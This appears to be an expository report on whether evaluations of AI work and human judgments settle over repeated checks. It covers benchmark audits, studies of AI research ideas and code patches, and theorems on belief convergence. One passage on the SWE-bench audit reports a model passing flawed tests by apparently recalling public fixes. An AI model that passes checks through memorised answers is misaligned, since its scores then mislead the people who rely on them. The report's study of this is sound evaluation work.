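More argument is most likely to improve a verdict when an able opponent answers it and the judge can and does check its claims. The opponent needs to know roughly what the advocate knows, or the advocate can hide a flaw that no one else can see. In the car example, a rival dealer helps only if they know about the other five inspections.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe more exactly how a person questioning a single AI model can check its claims. They count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, an organiser might ask an AI whether the conference schedule it made has any conflicts. The AI's explanation of how it made the schedule doesn't count as evidence, however clear it is. But if the schedule has to meet 100 requirements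 and breaks one of them, checking a requirement chosen at random has a 1% chance of exposing the conflict. The organiser has to choose the requirement, because the AI could steer them towards ones that the schedule meets.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for the judge's mistakes. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. In the 100-step argument, a judge needs 95 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the false step. If the judge wrongly rejects one true step in 100, a sound argument will pass all 95 checks only 38% of the time. If the judge wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the argument will pass 91% of the time. Breaking an argument into smaller steps can make each one easier to judge, but it also increases the number of checks. A sound argument therefore becomes more likely to pass only if the error rate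 per check falls by a larger factor than the number of checks rises.

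## Do verdicts on AI work survive a closer look?

People can sometimes check an AI model's work by using it, which may reveal more than rereading it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had read and scored proposals for new ways to prompt language models, some written by human researchers and others by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI's ideas scored higher on average.

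Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, reviewed the papers and code. "Effectiveness" in the table means how well reviewers expected the method to work or, after the experiments, how well it had worked.

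| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas | p-value of the extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone executed them, and lower on all four afterwards. This is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse. If each idea counts once, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant (the smallest p-value is 0.175). If all 181 reviews count separately, the human lead is significant on every measure in the table except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent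 evidence.

### Why the AI ideas lost their lead

The second set of reviewers may have been stricter. They came from a similar population and used similar guidelines, but they read papers rather than proposals. Strictness alone would have lowered the scores of both AI and human ideas, though, and the human ideas fell noticeably only in their overall score. Comparing the two drops removes the effect of any change in standards that applied equally to both.

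Regression to the mean could also explain the fall. Very high scores tend to drop on a second measurement because luck raised some of them the first time. Si and colleagues reduced this risk by assigning ideas at random instead of picking the AI ideas with the best scores, but by chance they may still have drawn some AI ideas that the first reviewers had overrated. Comparing the early scores of the 24 AI ideas they drew with those of the AI ideas nobody carried out would show how much of the fall this could explain.

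The researchers might also have damaged the AI ideas while carrying them out. They made about three changes per idea to both AI and human ideas, and Si and colleagues allowed changes only to details of the experiments, such as the choice of dataset. But six AI ideas, and no human ones, lost a proposed human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these six had excited reviewers largely because it promised a study with native speakers of many languages, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

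People working on AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. The reviewers still rated the two kinds of project almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 didn't finish, but only one stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

The reversal probably happened because the later reviewers had new information about the ideas. Before the experiments, reviewers had to predict how effective a method would be, and some wrote that they would like the paper if the method turned out to work. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, took a lot of resources to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Spending another hour on the proposals might not have produced the same reversal.

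For most measures, an idea's scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. The averages for human ideas stayed steady because the rises and falls of individual ideas cancelled out, so the steady averages are not evidence that the first reviewers could tell which ideas would succeed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, and all the ideas concerned prompting, so the size of the gap may not apply to current AI systems or other fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare proposals from newer models with the ideas in papers published in 2026, without telling them which were which. The AI proposals trailed least in presentation and most in expected success. Here the experts noticed a weakness before anyone ran an experiment. However, the human ideas had already been tested and published, so they were a stronger comparison group than the untested ones in the earlier study.

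Judges can prefer untested ideas to ones that held up when researchers carried them out. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge given only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and access to retrieved sources did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but nobody had run the experiments that would show it.

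### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests can provide a first verdict on software at little cost. AI companies have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, to measure progress in programming. For each problem, an AI model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), which counts as correct if it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the verdicts of maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts.

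Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. After correcting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would reject about half the patches that had passed the tests. Sometimes the code was badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. In more serious cases, it broke something else or failed to solve the original problem.

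To measure the inconsistency, METR gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated checks. Still, they reversed nearly a third of the projects' earlier decisions, and many experiments on careful judgment lack this kind of baseline.

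METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This correction allows for good patches that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad ones that they wrongly accept. If maintainers accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only 41% of the patches were good. The corrected scores may therefore be too high. The share of patches that maintainers accepted was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests before the correction, and 24 points below it afterwards.

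METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study with METR staff as reviewers, had also found that automatic scoring overestimates what AI models can do. Neither study followed a patch through revision and further reviews, so they don't show whether maintainers' verdicts eventually stop changing.

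### Auditing the tests

The ideas and patches received two verdicts each, but the problems in SWE-bench Verified have had three rounds of evaluation. The original benchmark, released in 2023, took problems and tests from the history of real projects. The tests were often unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It released these as a "human-validated" set (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

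OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the next round of review. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the AI model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

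The 2024 review dropped 71% of the problems it considered, and the flaws found in 2026 affect about 82 of the 500 that remained, or 16%. That 16% is a minimum, because the 2026 audit re-examined only 138 of the 500, so the two figures don't show that the error rate fell. The 59.4% flaw rate among those 138 isn't a fair estimate for the whole set either, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely.

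METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair tests. They reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one problem. The sample is small, and a maintainer can reject a working patch for poor style. An unfair test also gives the right verdict when the patch is bad anyway. The two results are therefore compatible, but they give very different impressions of how often the first verdict was too harsh.

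The 2026 audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one case, it used a detail of the real fix that the instructions didn't contain. The fixes are public, so a model can learn them in training and could pass a flawed test by remembering the expected answer. Its rising score would then no longer mean that it was better at programming.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. Human engineers judged 249 of them broken (34% of the whole benchmark), while AI agents and a researcher, in a separate review, judged 200 broken (27%). Both shares could be higher if the filter missed some broken tasks.

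### An exam with a disputed answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of expert review before the set's release, followed by a period when the public could report mistakes. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

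FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. The exam's makers then had experts check a health-focused subset, and the experts disputed 18% of the answers. This figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the apparent improvement from 29% to 18% could therefore come from the counting rule.

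FutureHouse blames the errors on the incentives given to question writers. The exam's makers accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong, which also favours questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and AI models correctly answer 80% of the others. If the models never match a wrong key, all the faulty questions pass the filter but only a fifth of the sound ones do. Faulty questions then make up 21% of the exam.

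The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by the team's own experts. The team accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the flawed questions that seemed repairable, which led to 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are still uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because settling them would need further sources or specialist knowledge.

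A revision could correct the question, the worked solution or the answer, so these figures don't mean that 46% of the original answers were wrong. AI models' scores give a rough idea of how many errors were serious. They rose by 7–10 percentage points on the revised exam overall, and by 30–40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If those items account for all of the improvement, they make up 18–33% of the exam, similar to what the two earlier checks found.

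The higher scores are weaker evidence that the corrections were right. AI models helped to identify errors and suggest repairs, so the new answer key may have moved towards the models' answers even where those answers were wrong. Having experts check the corrections without seeing any AI answers would help to rule this out.

The exam has had more than two rounds of evaluation, but later rounds didn't clearly find fewer errors. The audits covered different questions and counted errors differently. Nobody seems to have repeated the same kind of audit on the 1,143 revised questions, which would be needed to tell whether the answer key is stabilizing.

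### A slower method that did worse

Someone who spends longer on a judgment may use the time badly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate AI-written legal documents for 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments for a court case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document to an excellent, good or intermediate standard. For some tasks, the lawyers scored documents one at a time with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written. For others, they read two documents and chose the better one.

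| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Higher-quality document did better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, pooling all lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The correlations are much further apart than the percentages because pooling judgments magnifies a small difference in accuracy. There were about 17 direct comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 people each have an independent 66.9% chance of choosing the better document, their majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right about 64% of the time.

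The rubrics did badly partly because documents of different quality often met the same criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Experienced lawyers may also recognise a persuasive argument without being able to list what makes it persuasive. Something similar may explain why the panel of AI models reversed its preference when it stopped using a list of criteria, though in that case nobody knew which verdict was right.

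Length may explain much of direct comparison's success, however, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers make 300 further comparisons in which the lower-quality document was the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of direct comparison's advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, its success rate would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. The comparison with the rubric isn't quite fair, because the rubric's figure isn't corrected for length, and a longer legal document may be better because it covers more exceptions.

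The intended quality levels are also an imperfect measure of the lawyers' accuracy. When another AI model compared documents from neighbouring levels, it preferred the one from the higher level only 69% of the time for excellent against good, and 67% for good against intermediate. Yang and colleagues deliberately avoided making the differences obvious, but some "excellent" documents may have been no better than the "good" ones. Still, spending extra minutes with a rubric didn't make the lawyers more accurate. The two methods were used in parallel on different tasks, so this experiment compares evaluators rather than tracking successive verdicts. A rubric can still be worth the time if someone needs to know what was wrong with a document.

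### How far experts agree on research proposals

AI developers would like models to judge research proposals, but first they need a standard to compare the models' judgments with. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so the study could compare scores from before and after to test whether discussion brought the two pairs' scores closer together.

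| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, researchers agreed about as often as they would have by flipping coins, and discussion didn't help, much as meetings didn't bring separate grant panels closer to agreement with each other. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise from 53% agreement for all judgments before discussion to 68% for confident ones afterwards. But 6 of those 15 points come from counting only confident judgments, which already agreed more often before discussion. The other nine could easily be due to chance, since there were only 76 confident judgments before discussion and 65 afterwards. Confident judgments were also less than a fifth of the total.

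For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, using only experts who scored both proposals, is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Experts agree fairly well on the clearest cases, but these figures are little evidence of how well they agree on the many proposals that fall closer together.

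More time might have helped. On LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. The AI model Claude Fable 5 did benefit from more thinking. It agreed with the experts on 48% of pairs at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, although with 92 pairs the margin of error on each figure is about ten points. It was also the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

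Recordings of the discussions suggest how many disagreements more care could resolve. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time could resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Carrying out the proposal might settle these, as it did for the prompting ideas. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More information might not settle these disagreements, as with grant reviewers who value different things.

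## When does mathematics guarantee that opinions settle?

Several theorems guarantee convergence under different assumptions. Some apply to any sequence of reversals, and others to people who learn from evidence or from one another in a particular way.

### Reversals that become rarer

Let pₙ be the probability that a verdict reverses at step n. If the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 the verdict eventually stops reversing. This is the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. It holds because the chance of any reversal after step N is at most the sum of the later probabilities, which shrinks to zero as N grows if the whole sum is finite. The reversals don't have to be independent.

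If reversals are independent and their probabilities sum to infinity, then with probability 1 they never stop, even if they become very rare. The table compares two evaluators whose reversals are independent. From step 2 onward, one reverses with probability 1/n at step n, and the other with probability 1/n².

| | 1/n | 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reversal at step 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Sum of the chances over all steps | Infinite | 0.64 |
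| Chance of at least one reversal in steps 101–1,000 | 90% | 0.89% |
| Chance of at least one reversal in steps 101–10,000 | 99% | 0.98% |
| Chance of any reversal after step 100 | 100% | 0.99% |

If an evaluator reverses the verdict at step n with probability 1/n, the chance of no reversal after step N and up to step M is exactly N/M. Someone who watched this evaluator from step 101 to step 200 would have a 50% chance of seeing no reversals, and might well conclude that the verdict had settled.

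Real data would rarely be enough to tell these two evaluators apart. The imaginary group described earlier reversed 20%, 9% and 4% of its verdicts on 100 answers. A rate of 20%/n predicts 20%, 10% and 6.7%, while 20%/n² predicts 20%, 5% and 2.2%. With only 100 answers, the group's figures are compatible with both formulas, but only the second guarantees that the reversals eventually stop.

If reversals depend on one another, an infinite sum of reversal rates doesn't prove that the reversals continue forever. Suppose evaluators reverse their verdict on each case at every step until they master its hidden difficulty, and never reverse it after that. If half the cases are still unmastered at step 2, a third at step 3 and so on, the reversal rate at step n is 1/n. These rates have an infinite sum, yet every case eventually settles.

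Human evaluators are likely to fail the finite-sum test because their reversal rate may never approach zero. In the kidney studies, people's answers to controversial cases varied from session to session without any increase in care. If independent noise of this kind reverses even 1% of verdicts at every step, reversals will continue forever at a rate of about one per hundred steps.

### One Bayesian

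Stronger results hold for a person who uses Bayes' theorem to revise their credence in a claim (the probability they give it). If pₜ is their credence at time t, then E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at t] = pₜ, so the credence they expect to have after the next piece of evidence is the one they have now. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property holds because if they expected tomorrow's news to make them more confident, they would already have reason to be more confident today.

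For example, someone waiting for two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance. After the first toss, their credence will be either 50% or 0%, with equal probability, which average to 25%.

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between fixed limits converges with probability 1. A Bayesian's credence in a fixed claim is a martingale that always lies between 0 and 1, so with probability 1 it settles, whatever evidence arrives and in whatever order.

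If an opinion didn't settle, it would cross back and forth between two levels, such as 40% and 60%, endlessly. Doob's upcrossing inequality rules this out because it shows that the expected number of rises from below a to above b is at most a/(b − a), which is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for these levels.

This is because the chance of a large swing is limited. A person at 40% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 60%, because a higher chance would put their expected credence above 40%. By the same argument applied to the opposite claim, someone at 60% has at most a two-thirds chance of falling back to 40%. Five rises and the four falls between them make nine moves, so their probability is at most (2/3)⁹, or less than 3%. Adding the chances of a first rise, a second rise and so on gives an expected number of rises of at most 1.2. This limit is lower than Doob's because it also uses the fact that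 a credence can't exceed 100%.

Doob's inequality restricts small swings less, allowing up to 24.5 expected rises from 49% to 51%. If a person approves a proposal whenever their credence in its success is above 50%, their verdict could reverse many times while their credence hardly moves. It could keep reversing forever if the credence converges to exactly 50%.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final credence is close to the truth. If the evidence runs out or has nothing to do with the claim, the credence may settle at 50%.

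People can break the theorem's assumptions without making an arithmetic mistake. The theorem requires a fixed claim, but evaluators often decide what they are judging as they go, like the grant panels that worked out their own meaning for a score of 4. It also assumes that a person knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Such a person would never change their credence just by thinking, so the theorem can't explain why people correct their answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

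### A test for too much changing of minds

Researchers can use the martingale property to test whether someone changes their mind too much, without knowing what evidence that person saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)², and uncertainty as pₜ(1 − pₜ). They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

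In the example with two coin tosses, the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is also 3/16.

Augenblick and Rabin also describe someone whose credence that a party will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then up to 78%, then down to 44%. The movement is 0.209, but the uncertainty rises slightly, from 0.228 to 0.246. This could easily happen once to a Bayesian. If it happened in election after election, it would be evidence that the person was overreacting to the news.

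To measure how common this is, Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20% more than the forecasters' uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more estimates than average. Random slips in reporting could produce some extra movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. The forecasters were paid for taking part and not for accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better. Prices on a sports betting market, where mistakes cost money, moved only about 5% too much.

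Opinions can move more than they should and still settle. Someone who treats each independent piece of evidence as twice as strong as it is will change their mind too much at first, but the evidence will still accumulate and their credence will settle. Forgetting is a more serious problem. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to what they believed before the latest evidence. Under a natural reading of the model, their beliefs follow the most recent signals and never converge.

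In the extreme case, a person remembers only the latest signal. If each signal is right 75% of the time and the two possible answers start out equally likely, their credence will jump between 25% and 75% forever, while a Bayesian who remembered all the signals would become nearly certain. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the forgetful person is still perfectly calibrated, because whatever they call 75% likely is true 75% of the time. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that someone's verdicts will settle.

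Long deliberation may encourage overreaction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A discussion that raises many minor points would probably move credences too far, and one decisive fact might not move them far enough.

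### Two people who see the same evidence

Two Bayesians will each settle on some credence, but it might not be the same one. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who start with different opinions and watch the same endless stream of observations will come to make the same predictions, if neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible.

Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two people give to every possible stream of data. Suppose that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Let dₙ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event after both have seen n observations. Then dₙ → 0 with probability 1 under Q. If the reverse condition also holds, both people can be certain in advance that their predictions will merge.

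QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic initially gives heads an 11% chance on the next toss, and an optimist gives it 89%. After n tosses with k heads, Bayes' theorem gives them credences of (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9). The gap is 7/(n + 9) whatever the results, so it falls from 78 percentage points to about 1 after 600 tosses.

If the sceptic were certain that the coin lands heads exactly 40% of the time and the optimist were certain of exactly 60%, their opinions would never merge, because each would put any surprising run of tosses down to luck. People who treat a view as beyond question break the theorem's assumption, however reasonable they are about everything else. People may also see different evidence, or remember the same evidence differently.

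### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers predictions about future observations, but people often disagree about other things. Two economists may agree on what the next ten studies of a policy will report but disagree about whether the policy works, because they differ on how far to trust such studies. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a tiny uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can keep people's opinions from ever converging.

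Suppose a claim is either true or false, and each of a long series of public test results points one way or the other. Carla starts with a credence of 1/3 in the claim, and Dev with 2/3. Carla expects the tests to be right about 70% of the time and Dev expects about 71%, each to within a quarter of a percentage point. Each also allows a 1% chance that the results are uninformative, in which case every proportion of results favoring the claim is equally likely.

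If exactly 70% of the results favour the claim in the long run, Carla becomes almost certain that it is true. Dev thinks that informative tests would have produced a figure closer to 71%, so he concludes that the tests are worthless and returns to his initial probability of 2/3. If the figure is 71%, Dev becomes almost certain that the claim is true and Carla returns to her initial 1/3. Whatever the long-run percentage, they end up at least about 33 percentage points apart. Before seeing any results, each is about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

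Carla and Dev may agree for a long time before they diverge. After 500 results, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about two points, so nobody can distinguish 70% from 71%, and both are nearly certain of the claim. After 100,000 results they can tell the difference, and Dev changes his mind. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that as the uncertainty becomes small, beliefs can stay very close for long periods before they diverge, so near-agreement after a lot of evidence doesn't guarantee agreement after more.

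More evidence of the same kind can even undermine itself. In another of their examples, a university president has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it would make a candidate look good and five would make them look better, but 2,000 would make the president start to doubt what they had heard about the journal.

Under further conditions, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement survives such doubt if the probability people give to surprising frequencies falls off fast enough, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. People who judge research or hear a debate are rarely sure how reliable their evidence is, so the assumption that everyone knows what a signal means is likely to fail for them. The AI forecasters who distrusted each other's kind of argument differed much more in how they interpreted evidence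 than Carla and Dev did.

### Exchanging opinions

People can also learn from each other's verdicts. Aumann (1976) proves in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. A common prior means that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

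The proof only requires taking an average. Let M be the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. M divides into separate cases, one for each thing the first person might have privately learned. The first person's credence must be the same number q₁ in all of these cases, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. P(claim | M) is an average of the credences in these cases, so it also equals q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives P(claim | M) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

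Aumann's theorem gives conditions under which people must agree, but doesn't describe how they reach agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, prove that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations will agree eventually if they simply take turns stating their credences. Their statements must at some point stop ruling out possibilities, because there are only finitely many to rule out.

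For example, someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 9, and tickets 3 and 4 win a prize. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. They both know how this works. The number drawn is 1.

| Speaker | Credence that the ticket wins | What the statement rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, because she would then have said 0 |
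| Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, because he would then have said 0 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4, because she would by now be certain of a win |
| Ben | 1/3 | Nothing more |

Ann gives the same answer twice, but her second answer makes Ben change his. She repeats it after hearing his credence, so he learns something he couldn't have learned from her first answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat conflicting credences for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. A series of rounds in which neither person changes their credence therefore doesn't show that a discussion is over.

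Agreement can also leave useful information unshared. A LessWrong review of the paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, though comparing the numbers would settle the question. Such cases are rare in theory. If the dice were slightly uneven, Alice might say 16.8% for one number and 17.0% for another, and Bob could work out what she rolled. A real person could hardly state a credence so precisely, or infer so much from it, so people do better to share their evidence than their conclusions.

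In another of the review's examples, two people who are each 90% confident become 94% confident after comparing notes, because each learns that the other may have independent evidence. So a group that becomes more extreme through discussion is not necessarily reasoning badly.

### Can a conversation look too erratic to be rational?

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite list of credences, stated in turn by two Bayesians, could be the start of a rational dialogue that ends in agreement, as long as when one claims complete certainty, the other agrees at once. One of them could be 99.9999% sure of a claim and, at their next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite.

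This is consistent with Doob's limit on swings, because a possible conversation can still be very improbable. A Bayesian who is 99.9999% sure of something has about a one in a million chance of ever becoming that sure of the opposite. One strange transcript can't prove that the speakers are irrational, but a large collection of them would be strong evidence.

Human evaluators probably break several assumptions of the agreement theorems. The theorems require people to start from a common prior, but Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He doesn't consider this conclusive evidence against common priors, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies further assumptions that Aumann left implicit. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior people share and that each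 of them updates it correctly. Two members of a grant panel would have to be sure that they both reason well, and also that each is sure the other is sure of it.

### Averaging other people's opinions

People may respond to disagreement more simply, by moving part of the way towards each other. The statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this in 1974. In his model, person i's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t), where the weight Aᵢⱼ is how much i trusts j. The weights never change, and each person's weights add up to 1.

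*The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example with three people. The first trusts everyone equally. The second gives half the weight to the first person and half to themselves. The third gives a quarter to the second person and three-quarters to themselves. The first person starts with an opinion of 1 and the others with 0.

| Round | First person | Second person | Third person |
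|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Limit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The limit is 3/11 because the first person has 3/11 of the influence over the outcome and the other two have 4/11 each. If the second person had started at 1 instead, the group would have settled on 4/11. These shares depend only on the weights, so the group reaches the same consensus whether the first person was an expert or was guessing.

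A group is certain to reach consensus if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion. If nobody does, opinions can oscillate forever. Suppose the first person always adopts the average of the other two people's opinions, and the other two always adopt the first person's opinion. If their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they become 0, 1 and 1, then return to 1, 0 and 0.

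A group can reach a consensus that is wrong. Suppose everyone starts with an independent estimate that is right on average. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* proves that the consensus of a growing society approaches the truth only if its most influential member's share of influence shrinks to zero. If 100 people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, a consensus with equal influence has a typical error of about 1. If one of them has 30% of the influence and the rest share the remainder equally, the typical error is about 3.1. The paper also finds that how quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right.

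Real people probably don't keep their weights fixed, as the model assumes. Someone might stop listening to those whose opinions are too far from their own, and Wolitzky notes that a group can then split into camps that each reach a separate consensus. People may also give their own opinion more weight as the discussion goes on. If they do so quickly enough, their opinions can stop changing while they still disagree, and the group will look settled.

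### Settling without knowing when

In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently published work on procedures that, like the observer of swans, are certain to settle on the right answer at some unknown point. Let g(x, n) be a program's answer to question x after n steps. The program answers the question in the limit if g(x, n) eventually stops changing and the final answer is right. The program doesn't have to indicate when it has reached its final answer.

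One way to judge whether a computer program will ever stop is to run it, answering "no" at first and switching to "yes" if it stops. This procedure changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. But no computable rule can determine, for every program, how long to wait before trusting a "no". With such a rule, a computer could run any program for that long and find out whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can do this for all programs.

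A limit on how many reversals can happen therefore doesn't limit when they happen. The finite-sum test is more informative because someone who knows the reversal probabilities can calculate how likely any further reversal is. The complexity theorem about debate also fixes the number of rounds in advance. A person searching for a counterexample to a general claim has neither advantage, even if they search perfectly.

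Putnam and Gold's procedures keep checking forever and change their answer only when a fixed rule requires it. Human evaluators are unlikely to search this perfectly, because they get tired, stop looking, or change their answer without a new reason. The question must also have a right answer for the procedure to reach, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one.

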